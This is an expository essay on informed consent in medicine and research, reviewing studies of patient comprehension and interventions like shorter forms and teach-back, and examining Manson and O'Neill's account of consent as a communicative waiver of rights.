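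Anywhere from 0 to 52 of the patients may understand all four facts. The average across the facts is 62 percent in either case, and someone who saw only that average might think most patients understood what they signed. If understanding one fact had no bearing on understanding another, about 14 patients would understand all four. The real number is probably higher, since people with more education tend to do better on several facts at once. The average would have to be at least 87.5 percent to guarantee that at least half of the patients understand all four.

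An average test score hides the same thing. A group can average 70 percent because every patient missed a few questions, or because most patients answered everything correctly while the rest understood almost nothing. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to keep each patient's answers together and report how many patients got every important fact right.

Measuring how much participants understood does not establish how many consents were invalid. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*, a survey in western Ethiopia, found that only 26 percent of participants realized that a malnutrition survey was collecting data for research, and 27 percent understood that they could withdraw. Its full title refers to the "validity of informed consent" by comprehension and voluntariness. International research guidelines quoted by Bossert and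 Strech make adequate understanding a condition of valid consent, but that is a moral rule, which a questionnaire cannot establish. The Ethiopian figures show that most participants lacked this understanding, which makes their consent invalid only if valid consent requires it.

### The therapeutic misconception

Some volunteers can describe their trial accurately and still mistake it for personal treatment, an error called the therapeutic misconception. *Therapeutic misconception and stem cell research* (Cho and Magnus, 2007) dates the term to 1982 and describes the error as confusing the goal of research, which is general knowledge, with the goal of care, which is the health of a particular patient. The paper notes that both researchers and their subjects can confuse the two.

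In ordinary care, a doctor chooses a drug because she thinks it will suit her patient. A randomized trial assigns the treatment by chance, and its rules may limit how much doctors can adjust it afterwards. A woman with arthritis who joins a trial might know that a computer assigns the treatments and still believe that her doctors would never let her receive the wrong one.

Tam and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of participants had no therapeutic misconception and about 38 percent did (interval 27 to 50 percent). But the researchers counted participants as having the misconception if they did not know that success was uncertain, which is narrower than the usual definition. Under the usual one, a volunteer who knows that a drug may fail can still have the misconception if she thinks her doctors picked it for her. Other researchers measure the misconception by degree. Psychiatric News'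 *Therapeutic Misconception* describes a ten-item scale that runs from 10 to 50, and a percentage based on such a scale would depend on the cutoff the researchers chose.

Tam and colleagues also found the misconception more often in phase I trials, which test a drug's safety and dose in a small number of people. These volunteers were more likely than others to understand the risks, but less likely to understand the study's purpose or that its benefits were uncertain. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report something similar among 50 American cancer patients. All knew they had joined a research study, but only 20 percent understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried additional risks.

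A more recent Swedish study, *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, asked 80 men about a trial of surgery versus radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80 percent knew that the trial was randomized and compared two treatments. Fewer than half correctly answered questions about its risks and unproven nature.

Researchers can easily overcount the therapeutic misconception if they only ask people why they joined a trial. A woman with advanced cancer who says she joined "to get better" may know that her chances are poor. She has the misconception only if she expects to be treated in the trial as her own doctor would treat her, so researchers have to ask what she expects as well as what she hopes for.

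### Shorter forms

The simplest remedy is a better form. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) tested one in START, a trial of whether adults with HIV should begin antiretroviral drugs immediately or wait. They randomly assigned 77 clinics to a standard form based on a 5,927-word template and 77 to a concise form based on a 1,821-word template. Right after signing, 4,229 people in 21 countries answered 16 questions about START.

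The main test of understanding was whether participants knew how the researchers would decide who started treatment early. 82.0 percent of those given the standard form answered correctly, compared with 80.2 percent of those given the concise form. After adjusting for differences between clinics, the effect of the concise form could range from about 4 percentage points worse to 5 points better. The median score was 13 out of 16 in both groups. Fewer people found the concise form too long, but about one in five in each group had joined without understanding that their treatment would be assigned at random.

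The concise form may have made so little difference because clinic staff also explained the trial to everyone. Its template was also only about one grade easier to read than the standard one, which was at an American tenth-grade reading level.

Ezekiel Emanuel, who worked on the START study, later worked on a trial that tested consent forms without any conversation. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues recruited 334 healthy American adults online, asked them to imagine being patients considering a stroke-prevention study, and gave each of them one of three forms at random. The long form came from a real drug company trial, and the short one followed a summary template that the FDA drafted in 2024. Participants then answered 14 questions without being able to look back at the form.

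| Form | Pages | Words | Reading grade | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 21 | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% |
| Medium | 14 | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% |
| Short | 3 | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% |

Readers of the medium form correctly answered about two more of the 14 questions, on average, than readers of the long one. Readers of the short form scored higher than long-form readers only by a margin small enough to be chance, and more of them wanted to know about the study's procedures. Plain wording, tables and timelines probably helped more than brevity did. About 95 percent of all participants felt well or very well informed, as did 93 percent of the long-form readers, who scored worst.

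These readers were not ill, had no decision to make and could not ask questions. So the trial shows that people can learn more from a clearer form when it is their only source of information. START suggests that much of this advantage may disappear once staff explain the study in person, although START's form was a smaller improvement.

START also suggested that mailing the form before the visit might help. At clinics that always did so, 86 percent of participants understood randomization, compared with 78 percent at the others. A gap of about 6 points remained after Grady and colleagues adjusted for other differences. They did not assign the mailing at random, and clinics that mail their forms may be better organized in other ways. Still, having time to read probably does some good.

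### Discussion and video

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions tested in randomized trials. Better forms and longer discussions significantly increased understanding, but multimedia did not. In a longer discussion, a volunteer can say what she does not understand, which she cannot do with a recording.

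Later studies of video have had mixed results. In the pediatric rheumatology study, people who saw a video had a median score of 11 out of 12, compared with 10 for those who read a form. The researchers took this as moderate evidence of no difference. The two groups did equally badly on the question that required an inference. As the study's title says, participants preferred the video, and that might be reason enough to offer it, even though they didn't learn more from it.

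*Video-enhanced informed consent improves patient comprehension in reverse total shoulder arthroplasty* reports a benefit for patients having a shoulder replaced. It is titled a randomized controlled trial, but the researchers assigned patients by date. Those who had surgery between April and August 2023 saw the video, and those who had it between October 2023 and January 2025 did not. Any other change at the hospital over those months could have affected the scores. The test had only seven true-or-false statements, so a patient who guessed every answer would get 3.5 right on average.

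### Quizzes and teach-back

A doctor can also find and correct a patient's misunderstandings, for example by giving a quiz followed by feedback. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a trial in which patients awaiting surgery for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, took a knowledge test and received feedback on it in addition to the usual education. They did better on the test at admission, at discharge and six months after the operation.

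In teach-back, the doctor asks the patient to explain in her own words what she has heard, clarifies or corrects where needed, and checks again. *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* gives a script for obtaining consent to gallbladder surgery. In the usual version, the surgeon asks whether the patient has questions, answers them, and asks, "Do you consent to the procedure?" In the teach-back version, he says that he wants to make sure he has explained things well, and asks her to state the risks, benefits and alternatives. This wording treats any mistake as a fault in his explanation, which should make it less embarrassing for her to be wrong.

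*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) was the large American test of this idea. At seven veterans' hospitals, researchers randomly assigned 575 patients awaiting elective surgery to the standard computer-based consent process or to the same process plus a "repeat back" step, in which patients recounted what they had been told. All the patients then took a test about their own operation.

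Patients in the repeat-back group scored 71.4 percent on average, compared with 68.2 percent for the others. The difference of 3.2 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than one extra correct answer on a test of 25 questions. The gap was largest for patients having carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck, who scored 73.4 percent with repeat back and 67.7 percent without it. The two groups rated the quality of their decision making about the same.

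Repeat back added 2.6 minutes to the consent conversation. The American providers were neutral to slightly favorable about it, and the researchers judged the extra time acceptable. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices* (Chima, 2013) found that 168 doctors surveyed in Durban spent 5 to 10 minutes on consent, so another 2.6 minutes would lengthen their conversations by about a quarter to a half.

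An average gain of three points could hide larger gains for a few patients. Most people who repeat an explanation correctly learn little from doing so, but someone with a serious misunderstanding may learn a great deal. The average doesn't show how many patients in the trial had such a misunderstanding.

Teach-back also lets the doctor hear a patient's mistake while she can still change her mind, which a test after the consent process does not. But a patient can repeat "a one percent risk of paralysis" without taking it in. A surgeon who suspects this could ask her what the risk would mean for her own life, or what she would do if her foot went numb after the operation. If she answers that this can't happen to her, he knows he still has to explain that the risk applies to her.

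## Manson and O'Neill's case against consent as disclosure

A surgeon who finds that his patient has missed a risk will usually explain it again, perhaps more slowly or with a diagram. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), doubt that better explanations can solve the underlying problem. They argue that bioethicists and regulators have come to ask patients for a kind of consent that nobody can give. O'Neill, a philosopher at Cambridge, had worked out much of the argument in two earlier papers, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) and *Some limits of informed consent* (2003). It has four steps:

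1. People picture information as a content that passes from doctor to patient, and this picture hides what both of them must do to communicate.
2. Consent to an act under one description does not extend to everything that the description implies or causes.
3. Anyone can describe an act in ever more detail, so no consent can be fully specific.
4. Rules that demand fully specific consent therefore leave doctors and researchers with a choice between breaking the rules and giving up much of their work.

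### The conduit and container model

English speakers talk of putting ideas into words and getting a message across. The linguist Michael Reddy named this way of talking the "conduit metaphor" in 1979. In *The "Conduit Metaphor" and the Nature and Politics of Information Studies* (2000), Ronald Day traces how Warren Weaver and Norbert Wiener used it during the Cold War to extend ideas from information theory to language and society. Manson and O'Neill call the resulting picture the conduit and container model. In medicine, the model treats the doctor and patient as containers and the doctor's explanation as a pipe that carries facts from one to the other.

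In the book's chapter *How to rethink informed consent*, Manson and O'Neill object that the model draws attention to the message and hides the act of communicating it. Informing someone is something a person does, and they add in another chapter, *Information and communication*, that it succeeds or fails against a background of norms.

Suppose the surgeon tells Ellen, who is facing a knee operation, that there is a one percent risk of infection. He could use the same sentence to warn her, to reassure her or to get through a list, and she has to work out which he is doing. She also interprets the sentence using what she already knows. If "infection" makes her think of a week on antibiotics, she will decide that the risk hardly matters. A retired nurse might think of surgeons having to remove the new joint.

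Ellen also expects her surgeon to mention whatever is important. If he stops after mentioning infection, she will probably conclude that nothing worse can happen, so he can mislead her without saying anything false. Spence may have misled Canterbury's mother in much the same way, even if he believed what he told her.

The disclosure model leads to checklists. If information is something to hand over, a hospital can divide it into items, print them on a form and check that staff have delivered each one. When a patient complains that nobody told her something, the hospital can add a line, but no line can cover a misleading tone of voice or a wrong conclusion a patient drew from a true sentence. So forms tend to grow, and O'Neill points out that long forms reassure administrators because they protect against lawsuits.

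This criticism fits hospital practice better than it fits the leading theories. Neither the *Belmont Report* nor Faden and Beauchamp treated reciting the facts as enough.

A review of the book, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), criticizes it for containing almost no case studies. Without them, it is hard to tell how much bad practice comes from a mistaken picture of information and how much from short appointments and fear of litigation. But a reader could doubt that the mistaken picture is to blame and still accept the rest of the argument, which concerns consent itself.

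### The opacity of consent

O'Neill describes consent as a propositional attitude, a state of mind directed at a statement, like a belief or a hope. Philosophers call such attitudes "referentially opaque" because someone can hold one toward a thing under one description but not another. A patient may want paracetamol and refuse acetaminophen because he does not know they are the same drug.

Likewise, if *p* entails *q* but a person does not see the connection, her consent to *p* is not consent to *q*. For example, a woman might agree to a hysterectomy knowing only that it will stop her bleeding. If she has not realized that the operation removes her womb and so leaves her unable to carry a child, then on O'Neill's account she has not consented to losing that ability.

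O'Neill also holds that consenting to something does not mean consenting to its effects. In her example, someone agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean, and so has not consented to receiving the bad news. She concludes that people give free and informed consent to "rather little," and that consent can therefore justify rather little.

Doctors might reply that patients consent to the rest by implication. O'Neill thinks this reply would justify far too much, since a patient's silence could then count as consent to anything she does not refuse. She may say nothing because she has not noticed what is happening, is exhausted, or is afraid of offending the people treating her.

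O'Neill's best-known example comes from Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool where a pathologist had kept the organs of dead children. Some parents had agreed to the removal of "tissue" and objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill held that the parents were right "as a point of logic."

The parents do seem to be right, though perhaps for a simpler reason. Anyone who removes a heart removes tissue, but a pathologist can remove tissue without removing a heart. If the parents agreed to the removal of *some* tissue, they did not thereby agree to the removal of organs, and their case does not need the theory of opacity. Opacity matters only if they agreed to the removal of *any* tissue without realizing that this included hearts.

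Manson explains in *Normative Consent Is Not Consent* that the Human Tissue Act 2004 now prohibits removing, storing or using organs after death for listed purposes without "appropriate consent." That phrase alone does not specify how a hospital should describe what it wants to remove.

Opacity about consequences matters less than O'Neill suggests. Ellen can consent to surgery without consenting to an infection, but her surgeon needs her permission only to cut into her knee, not for an infection he is trying to prevent. Tilton and Ichikawa, in *Not What I Agreed To* (2021), quote a similar case from the philosopher Hallie Liberto. A woman has sex knowing there is a small chance of pregnancy, and she becomes pregnant. She consented to the risk but not to the pregnancy, and her consent to the sex still stands. Ellen could complain if her surgeon had hidden the risk of infection, whether or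 not consent is opaque.

### How specific consent can be

If consent does not spread from one description to the next, hospitals might try to put every description on the form. O'Neill thinks that this is bound to fail because there is always more detail to add. Suppose that Ellen needs a new right knee joint. Her form could describe the operation at three levels:

- **One statement.** A surgeon will replace her right knee joint with an artificial one.
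- **Six statements.** A doctor will numb her lower body. The surgeon will open the front of her knee, move the kneecap aside, saw off the worn ends of the thighbone and shinbone, fix metal parts to the bones with a plastic spacer between them, and close the wound.
- **Twenty-four statements.** The form gives four details for each of the six steps. For the sawing, it lists the type of saw, the amount of bone to remove, the angle of the cuts, and the device that keeps the blade straight.

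If every detail divides into four again, the next level has 96 statements and the one after that has 384. There is no last level, and Ellen has not yet read about risks or alternatives.

Each extra statement on a consent form is one more thing for a patient to misunderstand. Suppose she has a 95 percent chance of understanding each statement, independently of the others. Her chance of understanding all of them falls to 74 percent with six statements, 29 percent with 24, and less than 1 percent with 96. These figures are only an illustration, since a patient who understands one technical statement is more likely to understand the next. But if valid consent required her to understand the whole form, almost every line the hospital added would make valid consent less likely.

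A form can also contain too little. The single statement does not mention that the surgeon will saw through bone, which Ellen might well want to know. O'Neill accepts that vague consent may fail to justify anything, and in their book she and Manson claim only that more specific consent is not *always* better. The trial by Emanuel and his colleagues, in which the medium-length form did best, fits this claim.

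In her 2003 paper, O'Neill suggests giving patients a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to get more and to withdraw their consent where that is still possible. She thinks it would be wrong to make patients deal with something as complicated as a mortgage application at a difficult time in their lives. But patients will not ask for further information if they have no idea that it contains anything important, so somebody still has to decide what to tell them first.

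The *Montgomery* test of materiality already gives doctors a rule for deciding what to disclose, and it requires far less than full disclosure. So the argument from endless detail succeeds against a requirement that the UK Supreme Court has never imposed. It does expose a gap in the rule, though, because materiality determines what a surgeon must disclose but not which of the countless things he might do in the operating theatre Ellen has permitted.

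### Hypocrisy or paralysis

Manson and O'Neill think that the official standards leave doctors and researchers either professing standards they routinely fall short of, which the book calls "systematic hypocrisy," or trying to meet them and getting very little done. The 2008 review raises the question of whether a patient would need a medical degree and an internship before she could consent. In a passage that Testing Treatments reproduces in *Rethinking informed consent*, Manson and O'Neill hope to see the "juggernaut" of consent requirements cut back much faster than it grew.

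O'Neill's papers give some good examples of the paralysis. A woman who tells her doctor that her mother had breast cancer discloses her mother's medical history, usually without asking her. If doctors needed the consent of everyone whose information they used, they could not take a family history. Genetic tests raise the same problem more acutely. A young person's positive test for Huntington's disease can reveal that a parent who has no symptoms yet will develop it, even if that parent has chosen not to find out.

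These examples refute the claim that consent is always necessary, but they do not show that the ordinary rules for surgery are impossible to follow. Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial understanding, and *Montgomery* requires only reasonable care, so a careful doctor can meet both standards.

The charge of hypocrisy is stronger against particular practices, such as having patients sign a printed statement that they have understood everything. This is hypocritical when staff have no reason to believe the statement, though falling short of a high standard is not hypocritical in itself.

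### Broad and study-by-study consent

Paralysis is a more realistic threat in research on stored tissue and data. A biobank stores samples and health information that researchers can use repeatedly for decades. When a donor gives blood, nobody knows what most of the studies using it will be. Study-by-study consent requires researchers to go back to her each time, although by then she may have moved or died. With broad consent, she agrees once to a range of future research.

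In *The Scope of Consent* (2018), Manson defends broad consent by arguing that all consent is broad. Someone who lends a friend her camera does not know which pictures he will take, and he need not call her before each one. A shopkeeper whose customer asks for five red apples may pick any five red ones. Likewise, a donor can permit any medical research on her blood without permitting the biobank to sell her data or give it to the police or an insurance company. Manson grants that the doctrine of *informed* consent is more demanding, because it requires specific information about specific acts.

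He seems right that a permission can have clear limits even if the donor does not know everything it covers, but donors may care about what it covers. A woman who gave blood for "medical research" might be appalled to learn that it helped develop an abortion drug. If consent is as opaque as O'Neill claims, the woman never consented to that study, because she had never thought of it.

In the discussion printed with her 2003 paper, however, O'Neill called it absurd to insist on specific consent for anonymized data, and said that, with proper safeguards, generic consent should cover later studies. This is hard to reconcile with her view of Alder Hey. If consent to the removal of "tissue" does not cover organs, it is unclear why consent to "research" should cover a study that nobody had planned.

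She could answer that the justification here comes mainly from safeguards and the absence of harm, and little from consent. In the same discussion, she agreed with a questioner who thought anonymized data did not require consent because using the data could not harm the donor. That answer holds only while the data stay anonymous, which is hard to guarantee for a person's genome. It also would not satisfy the donor who objects to the abortion drug, because her complaint is not about harm to herself.

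In 2001, O'Neill suggested a two-stage alternative. The public would first approve a system for handling the data, and individuals would then give a more limited consent within it. The Icelandic deCODE project, which linked health records with genetic and family data, used a process of this kind, though O'Neill notes that critics objected to how the project handled the public stage. She also wanted donors to have simple ways of checking what happened to their data.

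More recent proposals use websites to give donors continuing control. Under dynamic consent, a donor can change her preferences as often as she likes. Rivas Velarde, Lovis and colleagues, in *Consent as a compositional act* (2024), build on Manson and O'Neill's work but are wary of simply adding choices. They warn that a website's design can steer people, and cite evidence that extra options matter little to people who do not trust the researchers or the tool.

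They recommend spelling out who gives the consent, what it is for and who receives it. Choosing one option each from their menu for the goal, action, benefit, time frame, level of risk and jurisdiction allows 30,870 different consents, even before the donor chooses any recipients. Answering six questions is manageable for the donor, but the biobank has a greater burden because it has to honor each donor's combination every time someone uses the samples.

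### Whether opacity applies to an act

O'Neill treats consent as an attitude in her two papers, but in the 2007 book she and Manson treat it as a communicative transaction, in which one person asks for permission and another grants it. This creates a problem for the opacity argument, because an act can do more than the person performing it has in mind. A landlord who signs a lease for the top-floor flat has let the flat with the leaking roof, whether or not she knows about the leak.

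Manson returned to the subject in *Informed consent and referential opacity* (2013), a chapter for a collection of essays on O'Neill. *The Scope of Consent* answers the problem in detail. In Manson's main example, a patient lets a clinician take her blood, and the syringe happens to come from Scotland. She did not agree to a Scottish syringe, since she knew nothing about it, but the clinician does not wrong her by using one. Manson infers that what people *agree to* differs from what they *permit*. A patient cannot agree to something she knows nothing about, but she can permit an act that has many features unknown to her. Otherwise nobody could permit anything, because every act has countless such features.

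Something must still limit what the patient permits. Manson rejects the test of whether she would have made the same decision if she had known the extra fact, because people often regret consenting once they know more, and their regret does not cancel the permission. He appeals instead to the patient's background rights. She has a right that nobody put a needle in her arm, but no right concerning where syringes come from. She must know that the act is of a kind that would wrong her without her consent, and intend to allow it.

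On this account, the Alder Hey dispute depends less on what the parents had in mind than on what they had a right to control. If taking a child's heart requires its own permission, separate from permission to take a small sample, the parents never gave it.

Manson then supposes that the patient has a phobia of Scottish things. If she tells the clinician, he may no longer use the syringe. If she could easily have told him but says nothing, and he uses it, whether he wrongs her depends on what consent is. He does, though perhaps blamelessly, if consent takes place in the mind, but not if it is a public act. Manson leaves the question open there, but in an earlier paper, *Permissive consent* (2016), he argues that nobody can complete an act of consent in her mind alone. In his example, a woman tells her boss that he may ride her vintage motorcycle, privately confident that it will not start.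 It starts, and he rides it. She never meant to let anyone ride it, but it is hard to see how he has wronged her.

Some opacity remains on this view. Manson still thinks an act of consent needs a mental element and has a content. If a man pretending to be a woman's lover asks to kiss her hand, and she holds it out, she has not given the impostor permission. So a consent-giver's ignorance still matters when it concerns who is acting or what kind of act it is, but she need not know most other facts about the act.

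Tilton and Ichikawa offer a different account of how a short answer can have such a definite scope. They argue that social conventions fix whatever the speaker leaves unsaid. Someone who says "yes, you may come in" at her front door does not have to add that her visitor may not return in the middle of the night. People with unusual wishes can change the default only by saying so. Tilton and Ichikawa are writing about sexual consent and do not discuss O'Neill, but their view would also stop the regress of detail. Ellen's form need not mention the angle of the saw, or promise that the surgeon will leave her other knee alone, because she and the surgeon both take such things for granted.

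This works only when the two sides share conventions. A pathologist may use "tissue" for anything from a thin slice to a whole heart, while a grieving parent probably thinks of a small sample. Tilton and Ichikawa allow that even large groups can be wrong about a convention, but at Alder Hey each side may have been right about its own. The hospital was in a much better position to notice the difference, so it should have asked for organs if it wanted to keep them.

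## Consent as a communicative transaction

Manson and O'Neill describe consent as a communicative transaction in which one person asks another to waive a right, or set it aside, and the other agrees or refuses, under norms that bind them both. For example, if the hospital at Alder Hey wanted to keep children's hearts, it should have asked the parents specifically for the hearts.

### Waiving a right

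Suppose a dermatologist wants to show her students a photograph of a man's rash. She already has a duty not to disclose what she learns about her patients. She asks the man whether she may show the picture in next week's lecture, and he says yes. She may now show it there. She still may not post it online, and a colleague may not use it in his own lecture, because the man has waived his right only for a particular person, act and purpose.

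Surgeons have a standing duty not to injure people. Austin (2020), in *Towards a Coherent Model of Informed Consent*, reports that Manson and O'Neill give no complete list of the rights a person can waive, though they think most legal systems prohibit injury, poisoning, force, coercion and deception, among other things. A surgeon's incision would be an injury if the patient had not waived her right against it. Where there is no such duty, there is nothing to consent to, so Ellen's surgeon does not need her permission to think about her knee on the drive home.

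People often waive rights without noticing. One of O'Neill's everyday examples is taking clothes to the cleaners. Someone who soaked a stranger's coat in solvent would have to replace it, but a cleaner may soak the coat because its owner handed it over for cleaning.

*Advance research directives* (Heinrichs, 2021) describes consent as a declarative speech act, which changes people's rights and duties by being performed, much as saying "I resign" ends a job. The change also affects people outside the conversation. Once a patient has agreed to an operation, a bystander has neither a duty nor a right to stop the surgeon.

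Heinrichs also argues that consent is always given to a specific person or group. This raises a problem for advance research directives, in which people agree in advance to join studies if they lose the capacity to decide, for example through dementia. The family doctor who helps a patient write one is usually not the researcher who will rely on it. A milder version of the problem arises in hospitals when a registrar obtains the patient's agreement to an operation that a consultant will perform. The registrar can mostly avoid it by asking on behalf of the whole team, as long as the patient knows she is dealing with a team.

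The word "waiver" may alarm patients. Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, quotes an African-American participant in interviews about medical research: "When you sign that paper, you sign all of your rights away." On Manson and O'Neill's account, a patient gives up very little. If she lets a surgeon operate on her knee, she keeps her rights to careful surgery and confidentiality, and she can still sue if he botches the operation. The participant's fear was still reasonable, because the participant assumed that the hospital's lawyers had written the form to protect the hospital.

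A surgeon takes on commitments when he asks for consent. He vouches for his description of the operation, and if the patient agrees to it, he has to stay within it. Austin reports that Manson and O'Neill also expect speakers to have reasons for their claims and to be willing to share them, since otherwise nobody can take the claims seriously. So a surgeon who recommends a new joint over physiotherapy should be able to explain why. If he finds something unexpected once the knee is open, the patient's permission does not extend to it. The trainee who found one molar where he expected two had a good reason to leave it alone, even though his patient was unhappy when she woke.

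### Intelligible, relevant and accurate

A request and its answer must both meet certain norms to succeed as communication. Austin summarizes these norms as intelligibility, relevance and adequate accuracy, and all three apply to the patient as well as the doctor.

A doctor has to speak in a way that the particular patient can understand. If he warns a patient who speaks little English about "iatrogenic ureteric injury," she cannot use the information, even though it is true and important. He can also break this norm in plain language, for instance by listing six risks just after telling her that she has cancer. Patients break the norm too, as when a patient who has heard about two possible operations mumbles "I suppose so" and the doctor cannot tell which one she has agreed to, or whether she has agreed to either.

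Doctor and patient each need some idea of what the other knows and wants in order to say what is relevant. Suppose a singer is about to have surgery on her thyroid, which lies close to the nerves that control the voice box. Her surgeon spends ten minutes on the scar and never mentions her voice. Everything he says is clear and true, but it isn't what she most needs to hear. He may not know that she sings, so he should ask about her work, and she should mention her singing once she realizes that it might matter.

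The norm of adequate accuracy mainly forbids dishonesty. A surgeon breaks it if he says he has performed an operation many times when he has only watched it, but not if he quotes a complication rate from a good study and a later study finds a higher one. Anaesthetists also depend on their patients' honesty. If a patient says she has not eaten since midnight when she has had breakfast, the anaesthetist will put her to sleep relying on a false statement.

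A doctor may leave out irrelevant facts but may not withhold a fact because it might lead the patient to refuse treatment. The surgeon in *Canterbury* and the obstetrician in *Montgomery* both withheld facts for roughly this reason.

Austin suggests that the norm of giving reasons may oblige patients to share their reasons for accepting or rejecting treatment. This seems wrong for refusals. A patient who refuses treatment waives no rights and asks for nothing, so the surgeon still has a duty not to cut. Her doctor may want to know her reasons so that he can correct a mistake, but he does not need them to respect her refusal.

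### Taking a pulse and opening a chest

Manson and O'Neill do not set a uniform standard for how much the two sides must say. The 2008 review *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* illustrates this with checking a pulse and open-heart surgery, and quotes their call for a policy that "focuses on the obligations and expectations to be waived."

When a nurse reaches out to take a pulse, the patient can consent by offering her wrist. She waives only her right not to have it held for half a minute, both of them know what is going on, and she can pull away at any moment. A heart surgeon needs permission to put the patient to sleep, saw through her breastbone and expose her to a real chance of dying. She has probably never seen the operation done, and she will be unconscious when she might want to object. The surgeon in the Newcastle case may have spent about three minutes with his patient, which would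 be more than enough to get consent for taking a pulse but seems too short for surgery.

Risk explains much of this difference, but not all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an exam for testicular cancer with a doctor's careful look, from across the desk, at a mole on a man's cheek. Both can detect cancer, and neither interferes much with the man's plans. But doing the exam without asking would be a serious wrong, while the look may need no consent at all. This is hard to explain if consent protects a person's control over his own actions. It is easier to explain if consent is understood as the waiver of a right, because a man has a right that nobody touch his genitals and no comparable right that nobody look at his face. However, this explanation assumes a list of rights that itself needs to be defended.

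Heinrichs thinks the two sides must share an understanding of how the intervention will affect the patient, but not necessarily of the intervention itself. Ellen, for example, needs to know about the months of rehabilitation more than about the saw. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes the shared content a little differently, as an understanding of how the consent has changed what the two people may do to each other.

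In the discussion of O'Neill's 2003 paper, Margaret Turner-Warwick proposed calling consent to surgery an "informed request," since the patient is in effect asking for treatment. O'Neill replied that this raised the question of whether procedures should vary with the level of risk, and she opposed a single mandatory form for everything. The phrase fits people who arrive wanting an operation. But Ellen's request for a new knee does not oblige any surgeon to provide one, and *Autonomy in medical ethics after O’Neill* (2005) warns that some doctors comply unthinkingly with a patient's request and mistake this for respecting her autonomy. If the surgeon agrees to operate, he still needs to settle with her what he may do.

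Under a flexible standard, it is usually the doctor who judges what consent to a given procedure requires. A gynaecologist who performs twenty internal examinations a day may come to think of them as much like taking a pulse, though her patients probably don't. She can avoid this mistake by asking which right she wants the patient to waive, instead of how routine the procedure has become for her.

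### Information on request and consent that can be withdrawn

O'Neill proposes that patients should be able to extend the information they receive and rescind their consent, which gives them two practical tests of whether that consent is genuine. Asking for more information lets them check that nobody is deceiving them, and withdrawing consent, or knowing that they could, lets them check that nobody is coercing them. Patients who can do both have, in effect, a veto over what happens to them.

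To meet the first test, a hospital would offer information in layers. Every patient would get a short explanation, and anyone who wanted more could have fact sheets, leaflets and discussion, with time to take them in. O'Neill holds that a patient who stops at the first layer has judged that she knows enough to decide, so nobody has deceived her. That follows only if the first layer is honest by itself. A leaflet that opens with "a safe, routine procedure" could discourage her from turning to the page about paralysis, even if that page is accurate and easy to find.

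The second test works well for long courses of treatment. A patient can stop chemotherapy halfway through, and a volunteer can leave a trial. Someone who gave tissue for research can ask the researchers to stop using it. Surgery is different, as O'Neill admits: "I cannot have my appendix put back in once removed." The patient can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect, but after that she can no longer withdraw her consent. So the test is least useful for irreversible operations, where a mistake would harm the patient most.

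Surgeons can partly make up for this by asking for consent early. A patient who agrees two weeks before her operation has that time to test whether she is free to change her mind, while a patient who first meets her surgeon on the morning of the operation has perhaps an hour and is already in a hospital gown.

The patient also has to know and believe that she can withdraw. Some women in Convie and colleagues' review had operations they did not want, although they were formally free to leave. To make them feel free to do so, a surgeon would have had to tell them, perhaps more than once, that cancelling was no trouble.

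Being able to withdraw consent protects patients less when the pressure comes from outside the hospital. A woman whose family has told her she has no choice will find it as hard to withdraw her consent as it was to refuse. O'Neill makes a related point about prisoners and soldiers, who can understand a request but may not be free to refuse it.

Withdrawal of consent has had less attention than disclosure. Rivas Velarde and colleagues observe that existing models of consent to data use hardly mention it, although data can stay in use for decades after the donor agrees.

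### Ellen's consultation again

In the first version of Ellen's appointment, her doctor told her the facts and she signed a form she had not read. The appointment could also have gone as follows.

The surgeon begins by asking the patient what she knows about knee replacements and what she hopes to do afterwards. She says her neighbor had one and was fine, and that she wants to get back to her garden, where she does most of the work on her knees. He had not planned to talk about kneeling, but he tells her that many people find it uncomfortable on an artificial joint. She is disappointed, and asks whether she could manage without surgery. He thinks exercises and painkillers might get her through another year or two. He explains why he would operate now, and admits that some of his colleagues would wait.

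When he comes to the risk of infection, she says she doesn't mind taking antibiotics, so he explains that a deep infection could mean another operation to remove the new joint. After thinking about that for a while, she mentions that she takes blood thinners. She had left them off the hospital's questionnaire because she did not see what they had to do with her knee.

He waits until now to ask whether he may replace her right knee joint. He adds that a trainee will close the wound while he watches. Ellen agrees to the trainee but does not want students in the operating theatre. He gives her a leaflet and a phone number, and tells her she can cancel at any point before the anaesthetic. Two weeks later she still wants the operation and signs the form.

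If Ellen and the surgeon both took her "yes" in the clinic as final, she gave her permission then, and her signature only recorded it. The record is still useful because the nurses in theatre can use it to check that they have the right knee and that the students stay outside. If a hospital instead told patients that nothing was settled until they signed, signing would itself be the act of consent. Even then, Ellen's signature would permit only what she and the surgeon had already worked out.

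### Whether the waiver model still relies on autonomy

Manson and O'Neill deny that the consent requirement rests on respect for patients' autonomy. As Austin explains, they object that hospitals usually protect mere choice under the name of autonomy, and they see no reason why irrational choices should have a fundamental place in medical ethics. Requiring choices to be rational would be worse, since many patients would not meet the standard and doctors would no longer need their consent. O'Neill adds that consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as bold, reflective ones.

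Austin also describes a reply by Maclean, another writer on consent in medicine and law, who thinks that Manson and O'Neill have confused autonomous choices with autonomous persons. A patient who agrees to surgery because her sister had it has not chosen very autonomously, but her answer counts because she is capable of running her own life. The reply deals well with O'Neill's point about timid choices. It also requires less of patients than a test of how rational each decision is, so fewer of them would lose the right to decide.

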